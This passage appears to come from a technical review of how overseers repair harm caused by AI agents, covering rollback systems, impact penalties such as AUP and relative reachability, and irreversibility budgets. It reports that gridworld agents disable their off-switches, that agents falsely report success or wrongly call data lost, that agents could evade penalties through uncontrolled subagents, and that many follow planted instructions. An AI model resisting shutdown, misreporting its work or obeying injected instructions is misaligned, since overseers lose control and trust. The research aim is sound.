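3. The overseers discover that A's order was a mistake and cancel it.

Restoring the old figure of 100 would erase B's sale. Subtracting A's 50 units would leave −20, which is arithmetically correct but means the company has sold 20 units it doesn't have. No undo command can fix this, so somebody has to buy 20 more units or leave a customer's order unfilled.

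Atomix reduces such conflicts by making later work wait, or start again, if it depends on something unfinished. When four simulated agents changed the same orders, Mohammadi and colleagues counted no conflicts with Atomix and almost five per run when each tool call only locked the record while running. But this works only among agents that use Atomix, so customers and suppliers may still act before an agent's task is finished.

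### Mistakes that look like success

All five systems start undoing an agent's work when something signals a problem, such as a failed call, a crash or a rejected check. The purchasing agent gave no such signal, because every call succeeded and the contract matched the file the agent had received. A saga would have completed normally on day two, and eight days later there would have been no failed step to trigger the compensations.

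The overseers could use the saga's list of compensating actions on day ten if it still existed. AtomicFaaS deletes its record of a program's calls once the program succeeds, which makes sense for crash recovery but would leave these overseers without the record. They need to keep it for as long as it might take to notice a mistake, along with the details needed to cancel, such as the order number and the deadline.

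Staging could have helped only if somebody had compared the draft with the right information. A safety engineer who reviewed the product page would probably have noticed the false claim. A reviewer who checked the supply contract against the agent's instruction file would have approved it, because the file was wrong too.

### Redesigning the services that agents use

Most of these limits come from services that weren't built with agents in mind. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, a paper posted in October 2026 ahead of its journal volume, propose five changes to such services:

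1. A service accepts a label that identifies the agent's task, passes it on to any other service it calls, and can reverse everything with that label.
2. Changes are either tentative until the agent confirms them, as in try-confirm-cancel, or come with a compensating action.
3. An agent can make a change conditional on what it has read. For example, an order goes through only if the price is still $12,000.
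4. Each operation states whether it only reads, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it is reversible, and names the operation that reverses it.
5. The service offers cheap private copies of its data, so that agents can try out changes separately and merge them later, with any conflicts in plain view.

The first change would have helped the manufacturer most. Its staff could have searched the pricing software, the customer database and the supplier's ordering system for everything labeled with the purchasing task, instead of piecing the list together from logs.

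Outside companies would have to pay for this, though, and a supplier gains little by making its orders easier to cancel. Tentative orders also tie up stock. An agent's task may last for hours, and Mraz and colleagues leave open how long a service should hold an unconfirmed change before cancelling it automatically. Legitimate tasks fail if the limit is too short, and agents can block stock they never buy if it is too long. The five changes also would not make people forget a false safety claim they had already read.

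Mraz and colleagues expect better models to increase the need for such services, because people will trust those models with longer tasks and more serious actions. They also note that programmers are unusually well placed because Git already gives them drafts, commits and easy rollback, while people who manage supply chains have nothing comparable.

### Restoring the past or reaching the right present

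The company needs to be in the position it would be in now if the purchasing agent had received the right file. Undoing everything the agent did would instead return the company to day one, when it had no supplier.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, designed an undo system around this difference. They built it for the people who run email servers, and it has three stages:

1. **Rewind:** return all the stored data to its state before the problem.
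2. **Repair:** fix whatever caused the problem.
3. **Replay:** run the users' later requests again on the repaired system.

The system can do this because it logs what users asked for, not just how the data changed. If a faulty filter deletes a week of incoming mail, rewinding restores the mailbox as it was a week ago, without the mail that has arrived since. Replaying the log then delivers that mail again through the corrected filter. A database's transaction log would be less useful because replaying it would repeat the deletions.

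Replay can also change things that users have already seen, such as a message that the repaired system now blocks. Brown and Patterson's system therefore tracks these differences and compensates for them. Their prototype slowed the server only slightly and could keep days or weeks of requests on a single disk, even in 2003.

The manufacturer should replay the requests from customers and staff, but not the agent's own decisions. Running the orders from days four to ten again with the right rounding rule shows what each customer should have paid. For crash recovery, Mraz and colleagues suggest recording every model output and reusing it, so that a restarted agent makes the same choices. After a correction, however, the overseers want different choices, and an agent that reused its old outputs would sign the wrong contract again.

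The company also cannot replay the supplier's side of the deal. Suppose the right contract would have cost $110,000 on day two and costs $114,000 on day ten. Cancelling the wrong contract costs $15,000, and signing the right one now costs $4,000 more. The total loss is $19,000, but a repair plan that aims only to undo the wrong contract would leave out the $4,000.

### The original agent as repairer

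The agent that caused the damage is an obvious candidate to repair it. It may still have the whole history in its context, including order numbers and the reasons for each change, and it can start immediately.

How far to trust an agent with the repair depends on what went wrong. The purchasing agent's model worked properly but its file was wrong, so the same model can probably do the repair once the overseers replace the file. If the fault is in the model, or if an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's memory, the repair may go wrong for the same reason as the original task. An agent can also be wrong about which repairs are possible, as when Replit's agent told its user that a recoverable database was gone.

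Perera and colleagues tested whether agents can undo their own work. An agent had to book flights for three people, one at a time, and the test software always made the third booking fail. The agent then had to cancel the first two.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with written recovery instructions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
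| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The stronger model did no better, which Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucinations. They ran each method three times, so the differences between methods could easily be due to chance, and developers have released more capable models since. The result is still a reason to test whether an agent can undo its work before relying on it to do so, even when the task looks simple.

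A good test would also check that the agent leaves other people's later work intact, which is harder than cancelling two bookings.

### A corrected agent, fixed software or people

If the correction worked, the corrected agent no longer has the original fault, but it may not know what happened, especially if the overseers restored it from a checkpoint. Mraz and colleagues suggest giving a fresh agent a record of what the old one read and changed, and letting it attempt the repair. That record should come from the harness or the outside services rather than from the old agent's account, since agents often report success when they have made an error.

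Software such as RAC's rollback routine or AtomicFaaS can carry out a fixed list of compensating actions. It is fast and does the same thing every time, except in any steps it leaves to a language model. But it can't detect that a supplier has already cut the metal for an order, or that a customer would rather have a replacement than a refund. It works best where the right repair is the same in every case.

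People can make those judgements and negotiate with the supplier, but they are slow and make mistakes, especially in this kind of work. Brown and Patterson observed in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* that automated systems leave people with the strangest and hardest problems, on which they are most likely to err, particularly when they no longer practise daily. Staff who haven't handled a purchase order for a year may not remember how to cancel one. A company that plans to rely on people for repair should have them practise.

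Overseers can combine these options by having one party prepare a repair and another approve it. If checking a customer record takes two minutes, checking all 3,000 by hand would take 100 hours. If a script restored the old categories and left only the 40 conflicting records to staff, the work would take 80 minutes, plus the time to test the script. For the refunds, the corrected agent could calculate what each customer should have paid and put the payments in an outbox. Staff would check the calculation and a sample of the amounts before releasing the payments.

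A person needs to handle the supply contract from the start, because the supplier may accept a smaller fee or agree to provide different parts instead. The agent can still find the cancellation clause and draft the letter, but it should not be able to send the letter, since a clumsy cancellation could cost more than the $15,000 fee.

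## Impact measures

No matter how well the manufacturer carries out its repairs, it loses the cancellation fee, and some readers still believe the safety claim. Some researchers have therefore tried to change an agent's goals so that it avoids actions that are hard to reverse.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) opens with a hypothetical factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its goal badly. The designers can correct the goal at once, but the equipment stays broken, and the corrected robot can't do any job that needs it. The proposed remedy is an impact measure, which penalizes an agent for how much its action changes the world or what the agent can still achieve in it.

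### Task reward minus a penalty

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the agent's total reward in a form that covers most proposals:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ × d(s_t, b_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, and R_spec is the reward the designers specified. The measure compares s_t with a baseline state b_t, and d is how far s_t deviates from b_t. The number λ (lambda) sets the agent's penalty for each unit of deviation.

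Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* why they prefer penalizing irreversible actions to banning them. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase and lose a few seconds, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so a ban would rule out the omelette. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the penalty is larger than the gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the reward for the omelette.

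### Three baselines

| Baseline | What the measure compares the current state with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent may block changes made by others |
| Inaction from the start | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent may cancel its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The measure can miss delayed effects |

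Suppose the purchasing agent has such a penalty and is about to publish the product page on day nine. With the starting-state baseline, the measure compares the company with its position on day one, so every customer order since then counts as a change and the agent has a reason to stop new orders. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their example, an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before it reaches a hungry customer, because the customer eating it would be irreversible.

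Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted avoids this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this measure penalizes the agent at every later step for any lasting change, including changes it was right to make.

With stepwise inaction, the agent is normally penalized once for each action. On day nine, the baseline already includes the supply contract, the new rounding rule and the overwritten records, so the penalty covers only the product page. This method can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls off, the fall is part of the baseline. Designers can account for such delays by using inaction rollouts, which simulate the future from the actual and baseline states with the agent doing nothing more, and comparing the results.

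### Relative reachability

A simple way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. This gives every irreversible action the same maximum penalty, so an agent that has to break one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues solve this with relative reachability, which measures how many states have become harder or impossible to reach:

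d_RR(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0), over all states x

|S| is the number of possible states. R(s, x) is the reachability of state x from state s. In a world without chance, it is γ^N if the quickest route takes N steps, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and it is 0 if there is no route. When γ is exactly 1, the agent pays only for options it has closed off permanently. The "max" means that it never pays for making a state easier to reach.

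### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals that may have nothing to do with the task. It measures how much each action changes the agent's prospects on those goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅), over all auxiliary goals i

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and did its best afterwards. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward.

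The auxiliary goals can even be random. A broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that stays able to achieve random goals will often also stay able to achieve the goal its designers should have given it.

AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, which discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown improves its prospects on all of them. If AUP penalized only losses, the agent could hide from its overseers without penalty.

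### A small example

Suppose an agent has to put a new price list on a company's website. It can overwrite the old list, which earns a task reward of 1, or archive it first, which takes longer and earns 0.9. For simplicity, each option counts as a single action.

There are three possible states: only the old list exists, both exist, or only the new list exists. If the agent does nothing or saves the old list, it can still reach all three. If it overwrites the old list, it can reach only the last. With γ = 1, the relative reachability penalties are:

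- **Save first:** (0 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0
- **Overwrite:** (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67

The agent saves the old list if 0.9 > 1 − 0.67λ, which means any λ above 0.15.

For AUP, suppose the auxiliary goals are to sell at the old prices and to sell at the new ones.

| Action | Prospects at old prices | Prospects at new prices | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Save first | 8 | 10 | (2 + 2) / 18 = 0.22 |
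| Overwrite | 0 | 10 | (10 + 2) / 18 = 0.67 |

The agent is now penalized even for the careful route, partly because that route improves its prospects at the new prices. It saves the old list if λ is between about 0.23 and 4.05. Below that range it overwrites the list, and above it the agent does nothing.

### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people will want other things done in the same world later. Instead of a penalty, the agent receives a bonus for keeping possible later tasks achievable:

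r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V_i(s), over all future tasks i

F(i) is the chance that task i comes next, and the researchers made every task equally likely. V_i(s) is γ^n if the agent would need n steps to complete task i from state s. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and D(s) is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before that.

In this form, the bonus gives an agent a reason to take the sushi, because a future task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent earns the bonus for a task only when both agents could finish it, so V_i becomes γ^max(n, n′), where n′ is the number of steps the idle agent would need.

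With γ = 0.9, a task that takes both agents two steps is worth 0.81. If the real agent has made a mess and now needs five steps, the value falls to 0.59. If the idle agent could never complete the task, the task is worth nothing, so the real agent gets no reward for keeping it possible. In a world without chance, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Gridworlds and the off-switch

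Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these methods in gridworlds, small computer games in which an agent moves between squares. The agents were far simpler than today's language models, and each game was designed to expose one kind of bad behaviour.

Turner and colleagues used five games, each with a different action for the agent to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. In the off-switch game, the agent was shut down after two steps unless it disabled the switch. Two steps was too little time to finish the task, so the best outcome was for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail.

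| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
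| AUP without a model of the game | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability failed the off-switch game because it ignores gains. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five games if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the table is a better test of those two choices than of the two measures. Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with the baseline of inaction from the start, agents disabled the switch when penalized only for losses but not when penalized for all changes. With the starting-state baseline, all of their agents left the switch alone, which differs from Turner and colleagues' results.

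AUP's perfect score also required a perfect model of the game and simulations nine steps ahead. The last row of the table shows what happened without them. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. If the agent disables the switch now, its discounted future reward is 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so the figure is 249. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, which is too small to matter. Simulating further ahead makes the difference large, because an agent that keeps doing nothing is eventually shut down.

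Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task bonus in 2020 on games that required some irreversible actions. In the largest game, the agent had to collect three coins without pushing any of three boxes where it couldn't recover them. An ordinary agent and an agent with a bonus for being able to return to the starting state both averaged three side effects per game. The exact future-task calculation ran out of memory, but an approximation reduced the average to 1.04.

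### SafeLife

Gridworlds have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) made a larger test possible with a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The game's developers wrote that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) addressed that problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and the reward did not depend on the green patterns nearby. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of a game with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing.

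The game had billions of states, so the researchers couldn't calculate prospects for every one. Instead, they let the agent wander for 100,000 steps, trained a small network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. They also tested a simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with an ordinary agent | AUP's reward | Simple penalty |
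|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, and in the most changeable world it was much more useful than the simple penalty. The size of the benefit is less certain. When Turner and colleagues reran the first task with other randomly generated levels and nearly the same settings, just over half of the side effects remained under AUP. They also tested agents on their training levels, and couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one.

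### When undoing is the wrong thing to do

Penalizing an agent for deviations from what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start encourages it to clean up after itself. But the penalty can also encourage the agent to undo the good it was asked to do, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In the vase game, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. To avoid the penalty, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

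Suppose an agent earns 10 points for blocking a fraudulent payment and loses 1 point for each day the world differs from one in which it had done nothing. If it keeps the payment blocked for 30 days, it scores 10 − 30 = −20. If it releases the payment after a day, it scores 10 − 1 = 9. With stepwise inaction, it loses 1 point when it blocks the payment and would lose more by releasing it, so it leaves the payment blocked.

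Stepwise inaction also removes the agent's incentive to undo the harmful effects of its actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing it.

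One proposal is to measure impact from the start and rely on the task reward to protect the results that people want. An agent that moves a vase to safety would earn reward for as long as the vase stayed safe, instead of once for moving it. Lindner and colleagues raise three problems with this. The reward may be high enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of keeping the task complete, many tasks have no clear finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid shutdown. They propose using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from changes it made along the way. They describe the problem as unsolved.

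Undoing a change becomes riskier over time. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that reversing an old change can cause severe harm if other people have made decisions based on it. One example is a colleague's discount function that relies on the purchasing agent's rounding rule.

### What the measures imply for repair

Like Nayebi's score for irreversible changes, a stepwise baseline treats existing damage as part of the starting point. A corrected purchasing agent with such a baseline receives no penalty for leaving the supply contract, the overwritten records and the false safety claim as they are, so the overseers have to make repair part of the task and reward the agent for it.

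AUP can also penalize the agent for repairing damage. In the price-list example, suppose the old list is gone, but staff find a copy on a laptop they are about to wipe. If the agent does nothing, its prospects are 0 at the old prices and 10 at the new ones. If it rescues the copy, they are 8 and 10. The penalty is 8 / 10 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.67 penalty for destroying the list, because losing the list made the denominator smaller.

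The penalty depends on what the agent would lose by waiting. If the copy were safe on a server, the agent could do nothing now and restore it later, so its prospects would be almost the same whether it acted or waited, and the penalty would be close to zero. AUP therefore penalizes urgent repairs most, such as rescuing a backup that expires tonight or cancelling an order before the supplier buys materials.

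Relative reachability doesn't penalize rescuing the list, because every state is at least as easy to reach as it would be if the agent did nothing. It does penalize repairs that remove options, such as canceling the supply contract when the agent can't get the parts on the same terms again.

The feature that makes AUP penalize repairs heavily also protected the off-switch in Turner and colleagues' tests. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty on all change can get in the way of desirable change. Overseers who use AUP could keep the full penalty for ordinary work and give each approved repair a reward larger than its penalty. With the λ of 0.67 from Turner and colleagues' tests, the reward for rescuing the price list would have to be more than 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.54.

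### Language-model agents

The original calculations are hard to apply to an agent that works in a company's databases, because the databases have too many possible states to list. Recent research on language-model agents mostly still compares the world with a reference point, but in a simpler way.

Some benchmarks compare an agent's changes with the changes the task called for. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) describes two from 2024. AppWorld runs tests on the final databases of nine simulated apps, and these tests also catch unintended changes. WorkBench reports a side effect when an agent's changes differ from the expected ones.

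SABENCH, the office benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, uses a list of permitted changes instead of a baseline. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included at least one change that wasn't on the list. Across all runs, the rate was 22.1% when the item was part of a larger structure, such as a recurring meeting, and 9.4% when it stood alone.

A list of permitted changes suits repair better than AUP does, because overseers can add the repair to the list. But the list has to be correct. The purchasing agent had permission for all four of its harmful actions, so checking them against the list would not have stopped them.

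Researchers are also measuring lost options directly. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in 60 small worlds where reading a record can permanently prevent a later change, whereas most side-effect tests count reading as harmless or, at worst, a wasted step. A program computes the best course of action in each world, so the researchers know exactly when an agent should leave a record unread.

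*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses text records of agents' behaviour to estimate their empowerment, meaning how strongly they can steer future events. In principle, overseers could watch for a drop in empowerment. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay the same when an agent swaps one option for another, such as by replacing the sushi on the belt with a vase, so penalising drops in empowerment would miss some damage.

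### Objections and replies

Designers still have to decide which changes matter. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The system may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the measure counts every kilogram equally.

Designers may not need to choose very carefully, since five random auxiliary goals were enough in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds. Naiff and Goel add that people agree more about which changes are large than about which are good, so a cautious designer could count a change as large if anyone would. Both arguments have some merit, but relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent can do, which a reader's false belief about product safety barely affects. To account for that belief, the manufacturer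 would need an auxiliary goal about its readers, and would therefore have to know in advance that they were at risk.

Measuring the agent's own abilities also leaves a loophole. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can get around a limit on gaining ability by creating a subagent it doesn't control, because the penalty doesn't count what the subagent can do.

All of these penalties also rely on predictions. The purchasing agent would have used its wrong file to predict the effects of publishing the safety claim and would have found nothing unusual. Small actions can have large, unpredictable consequences, and if the measure counts all of them, every action looks dangerous and the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures, which would average out disturbances the agent didn't cause.

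Kovalenko and Redchych mention research in which agents learn which actions are reversible from the order in which they observe events. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a more direct method for language-model agents that repeatedly restarts a test environment from the same saved state, tries different kinds of action and compares the results. The method uses these results to train a small controller that tells the agent which of four ways to proceed, one of which is to make an irreversible change. This works where developers can return the environment to a saved state, which they can't do if it includes a real supplier.

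The price-list example shows why λ is hard to set. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues' agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1, and in SafeLife a high λ made the agent stop moving. The usual advice is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues reply that the safe range may be so narrow that a single adjustment turns an agent that does nothing into one that does harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the AUP penalty to language-model agents and adjust λ automatically during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

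Small harms can add up even when λ is well chosen. Suppose the purchasing agent receives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.4 for each customer record it updates. It still gains 0.6 per record, so it overwrites all 3,000. The penalty makes each update less rewarding but doesn't limit the total damage. Kang and colleagues' software scores tool calls by how well an agent could undo them, and it also reports the cumulative loss for a sequence of calls. Overseers could use such a total to enforce a hard limit, known as an irreversibility budget.

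Finally, doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where the default outcome at any moment is a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. The false safety claim raises the same problem, because it gains readers every hour and an agent that leaves it online receives no penalty. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues defend the inaction baseline by arguing that an agent doesn't cause what would have happened anyway. That is reasonable for an agent that had no part in the problem, but the company published this claim through its own earlier agent. Carey and Everitt's caution condition, which uses a fixed level instead of the inaction baseline, would count the harm.

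Designers can replace inaction with a safer default, such as following the road. For the corrected purchasing agent, the default could be to take down any disputed page and wait for instructions. Someone who understands the work has to write such a default for each job.

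## Irreversibility budgets

A penalty on each action doesn't limit the total loss, which is why the purchasing agent in the earlier example overwrote all 3,000 customer records. An irreversibility budget limits the total irreversible loss that agents may risk before they must stop or ask, however much they would gain by continuing. Software outside the agents keeps the running total and enforces the limit.

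Approving actions one at a time has the same weakness as a penalty. Suppose a company lets an agent sign any contract with a cancellation fee below $20,000. Ten contracts with a $15,000 fee would each pass, but cancelling all ten would cost $150,000. Under a budget of $50,000, the agent could sign three and would have to ask before signing a fourth.

### Cost limits in reinforcement learning

The idea comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping a separate total of costs below a limit. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, credits the standard version to Altman (1999) and writes the limit as:

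E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ B, over all steps t

Here c(s_t, a_t) is the cost of the agent's action at step t, and B is the budget. The E denotes an expected value, so the limit applies only to the average over many runs. An agent that does no damage in nine runs out of ten and $100,000 of damage in the tenth meets a budget of $10,000, but a company that runs it once could still lose $100,000.

Later researchers made the limit hold in every run by keeping a balance. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), the balance K starts at M, the total damage allowed, and falls by the damage D at each step:

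K_0 = M, and K_{t+1} = K_t − D_t

The agent observes its remaining budget, so it can learn to take fewer risks when little is left. *Sauté RL* (2022) uses the same method, and its experiments show that a trained agent can also work with different starting budgets.

Tomashevskiy divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and blocks any action that would use more than this share, with stricter limits in dense traffic. In simulated driving, the method cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. Equal shares suit driving, where every moment carries some risk, but would suit purchasing poorly. With $20,000 and 400 actions left, the limit would be $50 per action, which would block almost any contract.

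In these simulations, a formula determines how much of the irreversibility budget each step uses. A company that wants such a budget for a tool-using agent has to decide for itself how much each tool call uses.

### A score for each action

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military agents. Each tool call a has a score ι(a) between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is, and the software adds up the scores:

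I_C(t) = ι(a_1) + ι(a_2) + … + ι(a_t)

The commander sets the budget, and when the total reaches it, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue. The agent must also show its tool calls in advance and how much of the budget they would use.

In Sahoo's hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5.0 and share a group budget of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the drones can use up the group budget while each is within its own limit. The commander gets an alert when less than 30% of the budget remains.

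Suppose the manufacturer scores the supply contract at 0.6, the code change at 0.1 and each overwritten customer record at 0.01, with a budget of 5.0. By day seven the purchasing agent has used 0.7, which leaves 4.3, so it has to pause after overwriting 430 records instead of 3,000. A person would then review its work two days before it published the false safety claim, but would still have to notice the wrong file.

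A score from 0 to 1 measures how irreversible an action is but not how much it could cost. A non-refundable $50 ticket and a non-refundable $1 million contract can both score 1. An agent therefore uses less of its budget by signing one enormous contract than by signing ten small ones, which is the opposite of what its overseers want.

The pause can also come slightly late. An agent that has used 4.9 of its 5.0 budget could take an action that scores 1 and end at 5.9, unless the commander spots the problem in the plan. Sahoo has not tested the budget experimentally and acknowledges that its measures still need calibration.

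### Charging for residual loss

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, replace the score with an estimate of loss. Both also worked on Atomix, the system that delays emails until a task is complete. They charge the budget for each effect, using a high quantile of its residual loss, which is the loss that remains after repairs. At the 95% quantile, the real loss should exceed the charge only one time in twenty. A draft order that the company can cancel uses almost none of the budget, while a signed long-term contract uses much of it.

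When an agent proposes an action, the software does the following:

1. It identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, and ignores any label the agent supplies. If it doesn't recognise the action, it uses the most expensive type that could match.
2. A pricing service outside the agent sets the charge.
3. The software checks three accounts: the agent's own, its workflow's (the larger job it is working on) and the tenant's (the company that owns all the agents). If the charge would take any account over its limit, the software refuses the action.
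4. Otherwise, it reserves the charge in all three accounts at once, before the action happens. Two agents therefore can't spend the same remaining budget.
5. If the action goes ahead, the reservation becomes a recorded charge. If somebody cancels the action or successfully compensates for it, the software refunds the charge.

The budgets renew after a set period, such as a day. A person can approve an action that exceeds the limit, but the software counts it against a separate allowance. The approval is recorded and doesn't raise the limit for other actions.

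### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this design in a simulation of a company's 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, though a typical order was about $15,000, and the company would accept a total residual loss of $250,000 over a trading day. After recovery, the company lost an average of 25% of an order's value, but in one case out of twenty it lost more than 52%. The budget system therefore charged 52% of each order's value, or $7,800 for a $15,000 order.

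In each run, a price alert lasted 50 time steps and made every agent 100 times as likely to propose an order. At that rate, the agents would propose about 50 × 50 × 0.05 = 125 orders during the alert, compared with about 24 in the other 950 steps.

| Control | Agents | Average loss, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on single orders | 50 | 2.4 |
| Checks on single orders | 200 | 9.7 |
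| Checks on single orders | 1,000 | 48 |
| Budget | 10 to 1,000 | About 0.48 |

With 50 agents, every order passed its individual check, but the company still exceeded its limit in all 300 runs. With the budget in place, it stayed within the limit in every run. The individual checks were enough for ten agents, but the loss grew with the number of agents because each one had its own allowance.

The budget kept average losses at about half the limit because the charges were deliberately high. When the charges reach the $250,000 limit, the company has placed orders worth about $481,000 and loses an average of 25% of that, or about $120,000.

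The result depends on agents reacting to the same event in the same way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this assumption on 38,452 records of agents' behaviour from two public benchmarks. When a shared resource contained a planted malicious instruction, an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it took the same external action, even though they were working on different tasks.

Newer models resist planted instructions much better. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside company made 720 such attacks on three Claude models protected by an automated check, and none succeeded. A genuine price alert is harder to guard against, because each agent has a good reason to respond to it.

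### Stopping the fleet after a loss

The simulation also tested a circuit breaker, which shuts down the whole fleet once the observed loss reaches the limit. When the software detected each loss instantly, the final loss was 1.03 times the limit, because the order that crossed the limit had already gone through. When losses took 50 steps to appear, the final loss was 2.2 times the limit, only slightly better than the 2.4 without one. The alert lasted 50 steps, so the fleet had already placed most of the orders by the time it stopped.

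This result shows that shutdown can do little about losses that accumulate faster than anyone notices them. A lower trigger, such as half the limit, would help if losses appeared at once, but much less with a 50-step delay, because the agent would still place orders before their losses appeared. The purchasing agent's overseers took eight days to discover the wrong supply contract, and a circuit breaker based on observed losses would not have stopped the agent any sooner.

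A budget avoids the delay because it counts the possible loss before the agent acts, but this means it also counts losses that never happen.

### When the charges are wrong

The software can guarantee only that the charges stay within the limit. The real losses could still exceed it if the charges are wrong. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways the charges could be wrong.

| Error | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
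|---|---|
| Charges set at half the correct level | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the alert | 59% |

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget. A $15,000 order then uses $3,900 of the budget and loses an average of $3,750, so a slightly unlucky day is enough to exceed the limit.

A budget also fails when an irreversible payment is labeled reversible, because the software treats the money as recoverable. The design therefore doesn't let agents label their own actions, but somebody still has to describe each tool correctly. Many tools currently have no label, and people often disagree about which label is right.

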